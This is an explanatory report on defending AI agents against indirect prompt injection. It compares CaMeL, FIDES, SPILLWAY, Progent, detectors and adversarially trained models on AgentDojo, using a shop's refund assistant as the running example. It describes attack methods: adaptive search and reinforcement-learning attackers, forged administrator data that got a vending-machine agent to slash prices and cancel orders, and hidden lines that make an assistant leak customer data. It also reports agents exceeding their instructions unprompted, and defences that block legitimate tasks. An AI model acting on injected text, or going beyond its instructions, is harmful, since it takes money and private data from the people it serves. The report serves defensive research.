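All the comparisons below use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

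In each case, the attack text appears where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. A language model isn't used for this check because a successful injection might fool that model too. AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and an attack success rate that counts each pair as one attack.

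The share of tasks completed under attack can be too low for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the attack text sometimes overwrites information the task requires, such as the contents of the bill the agent is supposed to pay.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly on GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without policies and none against FIDES with policies. An ordinary agent with the same labels and policies also had none, so any advantage of FIDES over that agent has to be in the tasks it can still complete. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack, and the last row gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

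| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5 | 10 | 44 | 43 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent in travel because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. On o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and better planners might complete more tasks, but not those that the policies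 forbid.

The count of zero successful attacks needs qualification. The team labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels were guaranteed to be right for the test. A real owner would have to choose them without knowing the attacks. AgentDojo's own checks also counted three successes against FIDES, which the team excluded after inspection. It excluded successes when FIDES had blocked the call, the policies permitted the action, or the attack had only altered some text. An owner might still care about altered text, for instance if it went to a customer.

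Two independent tests found that CaMeL's strict policies prevent much legitimate work, though both come from papers presenting rival systems and may understate its performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) used only the 16 banking tasks and ran each three times. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 runs with each of two models, and RANDORI, the paper's own system, completed about twice as many.

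*The LLMbda Calculus* also sorts the 144 banking attacks by what they need. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never include. These attacks, about two-thirds of the total, would therefore generally fail against a fixed program even without labels or policies. In the other 47, the attacker tries to misuse something that the task may legitimately need.

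### Recovering lost usefulness

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to secure designs, because the ordinary agent in these tests acts without asking anyone, while real agents often need a person's approval before they do anything important. The paper therefore measures how many tasks an agent can finish without approval. On OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of AgentDojo's tasks on its own. Adding labels, so that it asked only about calls that broke a policy, raised this to 36%, and FIDES reached 50%.

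Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59%. It runs on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can look for steps that don't break the policies. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a colleague's email lists ten things to do, an ordinary FIDES agent that opens it needs approval for each one, but PRUDENTIA asks once whether to trust the email and then works through the list. On o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

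These figures assume that the user approves every legitimate call and stops every hostile one. Vouching for a whole email also makes a single mistake more dangerous, because any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these requests need careful design and leave that to future work.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks only where an action goes, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment. Tools usually return identities in their own fields, such as an email's sender, whereas injected text normally arrives in free text, such as the body. The software therefore lets the agent use a destination that the user named or that came from an identity field. It blocks one that appears only in free text, apart from a few fixed exceptions, such as an address in a source that the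 user told the agent to consult.

Two additions make SPILLWAY more useful. A filter removes text that looks like an injection before the model reads it. A separate local model can reverse some refusals, for example when the user asked for a report to be sent to an address in the meeting notes. It can never reverse a refusal when the destination appears in text that the filter removed.

The researchers tested SPILLWAY in all four AgentDojo settings on three models: GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3 8B. These averages are for AgentDojo's standard attack text:

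| | No defence | SPILLWAY |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 30.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 41.7% | 47.4% |

SPILLWAY reduces the agent's usefulness far less than CaMeL or FIDES did in their tests. It also did well against stronger attacks. Injections from an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded 57% of the time against undefended GPT-4o mini and 0.6% of the time with SPILLWAY. Of one set of injections from *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks automatically, 1.4% succeeded against SPILLWAY. However, the researchers replayed attacks developed against other targets and didn't revise them in response to SPILLWAY's refusals. All three models they tested are small, and they did not run CaMeL.

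The narrower promise doesn't stop an attacker from writing to the shop as a customer and getting other customers' addresses. He is the sender of the email, so a reply containing them passes the check. Lim and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover the content of messages to permitted destinations. The filter might remove his instruction first, but it looks for known kinds of wording, and he can use others. CaMeL's fixed program prevents this leak by never fetching the addresses, and FIDES prevents it by checking who may read them.

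*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of agents that work together and adds a version of AgentDojo for testing them.

### What the guarantees assume

If several conditions hold, CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee that the software refuses every call that breaks a policy. This is stronger than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried.

The policies have to be right. Under the shop's second refund policy, the attacker gets his £45 even though every part of the system works as designed. CaMeL's designers admit that users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approving calls. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, but he was uneasy about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

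The labels also have to be right. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to approximate who may read it. If the shop labels its help articles as trusted and an employee pastes a customer's message into one, the customer's words become trusted too. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than the detector.

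The request must come from an honest user. The privileged model turns whatever the user asks into a program, so a user who pastes in hostile text without noticing lets the attacker influence the plan. If the shop treated customers' chat messages as the user's request, a customer could ask for whatever program he wanted. Policies would still apply, but separating planning from reading would no longer help.

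These designs also require trustworthy tools and tool descriptions. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions from the attacks that PRUDENTIA, FIDES and CaMeL protect against. The shop still has two sources of hostile text, so these designs cover customers' emails but not the tool descriptions that the connector's vendor writes.

The guarantees don't cover the model's own mistakes. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o, running under FIDES, treated a large payment as suspicious without reading its description and changed the password. The change broke no policy, because the payment amount was trusted data.

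### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

A more basic objection is that people want agents for jobs that nobody can plan in advance. An assistant asked to complete a to-do list must read the list before it can select its tools. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what its tools return. FIDES can read the list, but it is then barred from most tool calls that have consequences. In the banking tests, many failures came from tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. These tasks differ from an attack only in where the text came from, and the software correctly refused them under its policies.

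Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss and argue that developers should build agents for particular jobs, because they don't expect reliable guarantees from a general-purpose agent on current models. Costa and colleagues reply that many tasks don't need this freedom. They classify only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as needing it, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. In some of those cases, the planner needs only a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. In the others, the agent can ask a person.

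These replies work best for routine jobs. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and were written in advance, so they probably understate how often plans change in real work. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer test, AgentDyn, has longer tasks, plans that change along the way, and helpful third-party instructions. On its three sets of tasks, SPILLWAY with GPT-4o mini let no attack redirect an action, but completed only 45% of the tasks under attack. Even with a fixed list, an attacker's text can still lead the quarantined model to pick the wrong item.

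The shop is in a better position than the owner of a coding agent, because most of its 200 daily emails ask for one of a few things. A quarantined model could sort them into refunds, delivery questions and product questions. The shop could then run a fixed program for each group and leave all other emails to staff. An attacker could still get an email into the wrong group, so each program has to be safe to run on any email.

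## Training the model and filtering what it reads

A design that limits what a fooled model can do still works better if attackers seldom fool the model. Agents too flexible for such a design depend much more on the model's own resistance to attack. Developers therefore train models to ignore injected instructions, or try to remove the instructions before the model reads them.

### Marking and ranking text

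Two methods change only the prompt, so they work with any model and add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Spotlighting marks outside text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that both still rely on the model to follow instructions, so an attacker's text can still steer it.

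The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, trains a model to make a similar distinction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hierarchy ranks every part of the context. System and developer messages, which carry the operator's instructions, rank above the user's messages, and tool results rank below both. The model learns to obey the higher-ranked instruction when instructions conflict. If a customer's email tells the shop's assistant to search the mailbox for addresses, the model should ignore the instruction because it arrives in a tool result.

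A text's rank doesn't always settle whether the model should act on it. An email asking for a refund arrives in a tool result, and the shop wants the assistant to act on it, so the model has to judge whether each request falls within its task. The model can also misjudge a text's rank, because it learned the hierarchy in training and no software enforces it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained on the hierarchy, against five kinds of prewritten attack, and 47% of the attacks succeeded.

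### Training on poisoned examples

StruQ, short for "structured queries", keeps the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt. It then trains the model on examples whose data contain an injected instruction, with the answer to the original task as the correct response. For an agent, He and colleagues write this kind of training as minimising

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *H*′<sub>*t*</sub>)

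Here *H*′<sub>*t*</sub> is everything in the context at step *t*, including the injection, and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action the original model took at that step without the injection. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that action. The total is small when the model behaves as if the injection weren't there.

SecAlign trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones. Each example has one poisoned input and two responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second. Meta-SecAlign is a later model trained in a similar way and meant for agents.

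All three methods use injections that people wrote or that software produced from templates, so the model may learn to resist only those styles of attack.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that reads outside text and labels it clean or suspicious before the agent sees it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor. An owner can add a detector without changing the agent's model.

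Two other detectors rely on a test the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from instructions in the tool results.

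### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks that broke 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argued that defences should be tested against adaptive attackers who know how they work and have plenty of computing power.

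All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, selects the best attempts, and uses them to write the next ones. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient-based:** software uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would push it towards the desired answer. This is still unreliable for language models, and the team used it against only one defence.
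- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model revises its text over five rounds, and training then reinforces whatever scored well.
- **Search:** one language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and another rates the results from 1 to 10.
- **Human:** contestants write the attacks.

Seven of the defences can be added to any model. The team tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo with several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. In the table, "fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack text. "Search" is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 tries succeeded. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed when there was no attack.

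| Defence | Gemini, fixed | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
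| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The gap between fixed attacks and search attacks comes partly from the number of tries, but the search rarely needed many. Against Gemini, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. An attacker who can rehearse on his own account, as Radware's researchers did for ShadowLeak, can easily make that many tries.

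The GPT-5 Mini results show that a fixed test can mislead. The standard attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search showed that spotlighting and PIGuard did help, although they still failed in almost half the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

The other five defences did no better:

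- Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search raised it to 96%.
- StruQ failed in every case the team tried. The attacker's goal there was only to make the model print a chosen phrase, not to misuse a tool.
- Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks. The team bypassed it every time, with text that redefined the task instead of openly replacing it.
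- RPO, which adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, let through 98% of attacks by the reinforcement-learning attacker and 96% of the gradient-based ones.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, let through 100%.

Many of the successful injections didn't look hostile. Some presented the attacker's task as a routine step that had to come before the user's, so repeating the user's request didn't help. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many legitimate office messages. An attacker who knew about MELON's second run could defeat it by writing text that had a different effect when the agent was only summarising.

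More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defence it had, if any. Together, they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

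In the contest's MELON challenge with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON therefore stopped most attempts, but with hundreds of people trying, somebody still got through. These rates come from one scenario for each defence and mix skilled contestants with beginners, so they are weak evidence for comparing defences.

These results cover 12 defences and models that are now old. The attackers had some advantages that real attackers might lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score after each try. The team left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

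By the time Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security in 2026, developers were already training models differently. In image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks had also failed, but training that kept generating new attacks on the current model had made models robust, at least to the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI has since done something similar with language models on a large scale.

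### GPT-Red: training against an attacker that learns

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues trained it together with a varied group of defending models. Each round works roughly like this:

1. Software chooses a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may write, and a goal, such as leaking a key.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and submits a final version.
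3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
5. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a few files that an outsider could have written. It often settled on a narrow set of attacks when it trained against a single defender, but its attacks became more varied when it trained against many defenders with different weaknesses. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses for a recent production model's reinforcement learning.

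All the results below are OpenAI's own. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, compares GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of an earlier public contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. People beat the automated search in the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, but that contest counted a scenario as broken if any contestant broke it, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe the 13% as an average success rate. GPT-Red could also test drafts on the defender. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the people. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of situations and attacks that it would never consider.

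In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red used false data suggesting that its message came from a trusted administrator. It got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The agent had roughly the same authority as the shop's assistant and lost money in much the same way.

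OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red reliably broke models up to GPT-5.5, but only 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Indirect injections in the copied contest succeeded less than 4% of the time.

The largest reported improvement is against attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which the model may mistake for something it has already decided. The share of these attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

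The 0.05% failure rate is probably the least useful of these figures to an owner, because GPT-Red produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and settings left out of its training. For one set of attacks, they trained it on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on agentic coding, which they had left out of training entirely. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 failed between 11% and just under 50% of the time. OpenAI chose hard cases, and some failures may be grading errors, but these rates are still far above 0.05%.

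OpenAI had trained several previous models with earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the final version doesn't account for all the improvement. The company reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. It says it will keep using human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. GPT-Red is for internal use only, so outsiders can't repeat the tests with the same attacker.

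### Why more attacks produced a weaker defence

An automated attacker that finds many successful attacks doesn't necessarily provide good training material. He et al. compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that weren't used in training.

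The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. The test had only 40 tasks. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

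The larger collection also gave a weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a second model or a different training method, but only by one or two tasks. In the third, it gave a stronger defence by one task. The evidence that a larger collection can be worse therefore comes mainly from one pair of models.

He and colleagues think that the attackers kept repeating themselves. An attacker that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn rewards by reusing it on task after task. Both attackers had measures to encourage variety, but these compared wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few tricks.

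The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by how they redirect the agent. A language model describes the trick in each successful attack, and software reduces the descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies. A score *E*, from 0 to 1, measures how well the existing dictionary explains a new attack. If the attack works, the attacker earns an additional reward of

1 − *E*

so rewording an old trick earns almost nothing, and a new trick earns nearly the full amount. An attack that fails earns no such reward, which discourages nonsense that is merely new.

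PIPETTE's attacker collected 8,299 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others. Training on them with the same reinforcement-learning method reduced the worst hijacking rate to 20%, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues don't claim that variety explains the whole difference, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled tasks, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

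In the full system, the defending model checks before each action whether the latest outside text tries to redirect it and whether each planned call serves the user's request. Training also rewards the model for each word that would be more likely under an instruction to ignore the injection than under an instruction to obey it. This word-by-word reward helps the model learn which part of a long run went wrong.

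The more effective of two searches made up to 248 attempts per task. With this training, its success rate fell from 70% to 5% of tasks on the larger Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b.

These rates were measured against a rather weak attacker. In the same tests, the search hijacked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no defensive training in only 17.5% of tasks, and a version with Meta-SecAlign in 12.5%. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. They used a larger version of the model and different tasks, but also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the attacks, while He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters. He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. PIPETTE looks better than the defences it was compared with, but nobody has yet shown that it withstands an attacker as strong as those used against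 the 12 defences.

### When a filter stops the user's task too

A detector can block an attack and still leave the user without a result. He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with injections that imitate the markers separating one message from another:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 32% | 62% |
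| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16% | 64% |
| PIPETTE | 1.4% | 58% | 65% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly all of these attacks but halved the number of tasks that the agent completed. This drop occurred only under attack, so tests without attacks would not have revealed it. When PromptGuard flags a tool result, the software discards the whole result, including facts the agent needs, whereas a model that has learned to ignore the injection can still use the rest of the text. PromptGuard was also much less effective against some other attacks, including one kind that names the agent's tools, which still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% without a defence.

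An attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop could send an email containing an obvious injection. If the assistant later searches the mailbox for a customer's earlier messages and his email is among the results, the detector may discard all the results, including the customer's messages. Losing only the attacker's email would do little harm, so the shop should check each message separately and pass flagged ones to staff. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest mail, staff would have four extra emails a day to answer.

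### How far an owner can rely on a hardened model

The best argument for hardening is that it works on tasks that stricter designs can't handle. A coding agent can read an unfamiliar file and change its plan without anyone having to write policies or answer extra requests for approval. PIPETTE adds no second model when the agent runs, and its agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Hardening can also prevent harm that a permission system would allow, such as misleading text in a reply to the right customer.

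The argument against relying on it alone is that attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a success rate of 0.05% per try, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries, and at 4% the chance is 87% in just fifty. These figures assume that each try is independent, which isn't true in practice. A text that failed once may keep failing, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the figures suggest. A thousand emails would also stand out in a mailbox that receives 200 a day, unless the attacker rehearses elsewhere, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

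How much this matters depends on what the credential allows. No published attack success rate is low enough to justify giving the assistant the shop's original payments key, which could refund every order. The new key has a daily limit, so the shop can survive the loss when the model fails, and hardening the model makes that loss less likely.

Training against injected instructions also does not remove all of the shop's risks. A false order number, for example, contains no instruction for the model to ignore. In the training Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-Red's indirect attacks could change tool results and files but not tool descriptions, so the results provide little evidence of how well the training protects against a hostile connector.

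The shop can't retrain a commercial model, but it can choose one whose developer publishes results against adaptive attacks, including attacks left out of training. It should also mark customers' emails as outside text, which takes almost no work. A detector is worth adding only if it catches attacks that would otherwise succeed against the chosen model. The shop can find this out only by testing the two together on its own mail.

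## Checking tool calls and stopping a hijacked agent

Even a well-trained model sometimes proposes a harmful call, but the software around it can still refuse to run that call. A refund or reply from the shop's assistant could meet five checks on its way to the payments or mail service:

1. Fixed rules compare the tool and its arguments with what the owner allows.
2. A second model judges whether the call serves the user's request.
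3. An employee approves or rejects the call.
4. A sandbox and a list of allowed destinations limit what the call can reach.
5. The receiving service compares the request with its own records.

Few calls need all five. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions first, then allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible.

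### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as requiring that a message go only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then end the run, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else.

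An attacker's text can't change the result of this check, because ordinary code performs it. Writing the rules is harder. Rules loose enough for every task would let attacks through, and nobody can write new ones by hand for each request. In Progent, people write a few permanent rules, and a language model writes the others from the user's request. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, the software applies new rules *P*′ automatically only when

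*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so automatic changes can only remove permissions. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, tests this condition. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email, and the email asks for a Slack post summarizing recent messages in the inbox. The rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack expand its access, so they need approval. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack name, a rule limiting posts to that name takes effect immediately because it only narrows access. If one of the inbox messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need further permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

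Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench (ASB). The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the software approve every expansion, so these results depend on how well the model wrote the rules, not on the approval step. With a security-conscious reviewer, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but the system makes an extra model call after each tool call to decide whether the rules need updating, and sometimes another to update them.

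*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could loosen the rules through these updates. The solver can detect when an update loosens the rules, but not whether the user would want that, so the protection depends on the approver's judgement.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built at Google that has no such updates. A model writes the rules once, using only the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as a list of contacts, so it never sees the body of an email. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model's rules allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's account, to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbade it to delete anything. The model also wrote a reason for each rule that a person could review. Under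 these rules, the agent could still send confidential text to a dishonest colleague if the subject contained "urgent".

In a small trial with 20 office tasks, an agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 without rules, 12.2 with a fixed rule that only forbade deletion, and none with a fixed rule against all changes. Conseca blocked an injected request to forward mail, except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The trial tested only this one attack, so it is weak evidence of how often Conseca would fail. Writing Conseca's rules can add seconds to each task.

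Progent can handle a to-do list that arrives by email if somebody approves the expanded permissions, while Conseca can't determine in advance what the list will require. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it could allow an agent to send a thousand emails that would each be harmless alone. Progent doesn't cover attacks that need only permitted tool calls, or attacks through the text of the agent's answer, such as the image link in EchoLeak.

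### Two rules for the shop

The shop's work is repetitive enough that staff can write the rules themselves. In the rules below, ordinary software fills in the values in capitals for each email before the assistant reads it. `SENDER` is an address the mail server has authenticated, and the other values come from the shop's returns records.

```
REFUNDS
allow   refund(order, amount)
when    order is one of RETURNED_ORDERS for SENDER
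and     amount is at most VALUE_RETURNED for that order
else    hold for staff

OUTGOING EMAIL
allow   send_email(to, body)
when    SENDER is the only recipient
and     body contains no address, phone number or order
        number that belongs to another customer
and     body links only to the shop's own website
else    hold for staff
```

| | Refund rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate call it allows | £15 for a cable that the warehouse has received | A reply telling the customer that her refund is on its way |
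| Attack it stops | A customer returns the cable but gives the order number of £45 headphones he kept | A hidden line leads the assistant to list other customers' addresses in its reply |
| Attack it misses | A customer returns an old, broken pair of headphones, and the warehouse records the new pair as returned | The reply describes other customers' complaints, or spells out their addresses in words |

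The shop could prevent the leak in the last row with a third rule that lets the assistant search only for messages from `SENDER`. A rule like this can't prevent the headphone fraud, because the returns record itself is wrong and somebody in the warehouse has to open the box to find that out.

The rules also hold some legitimate tool calls for staff review. If a cup arrives broken, for example, the customer has nothing to return, so the refund goes to staff. If four of the 12 daily refunds under £50 are for broken items, staff will handle seven refunds a day instead of three.

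### Judging whether a call serves the task

For less predictable work, a model can compare each call with the user's request. In *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a language model extracts the instructions from every message and scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction or call contributes to each of the user's tasks. If a call's scores add up to zero, the software blocks it and sends the agent an explanation and a reminder of what the user wanted.

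In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three attack texts from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of the user's tasks under attack, up from 50.1%. However, Task Shield's judging model also reads tool results, so an attacker can write text aimed at it. Checking every message takes extra model calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges the agent's tool calls. It sees the user's messages and the calls themselves, but not the tool results or the agent's reasons for a call. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees only an attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

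The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful and a slower review of what the filter blocked. In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the review reduced this to 0.4%. The two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions without any attacker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

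These rates depend heavily on which cases are tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex failed in 19.0% of runs without a check and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review. Anthropic's latest models failed in 0.09% of runs without a check and in none with auto mode. Because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without a check, the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier adds. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks were optimised against an older Claude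 model, not against either check.

The classifier also can't tell where an argument came from, because it isn't given tool results. In the shop's mail example, it would receive a standing request to pay refunds and then a refund, with no sign that the order number was false.

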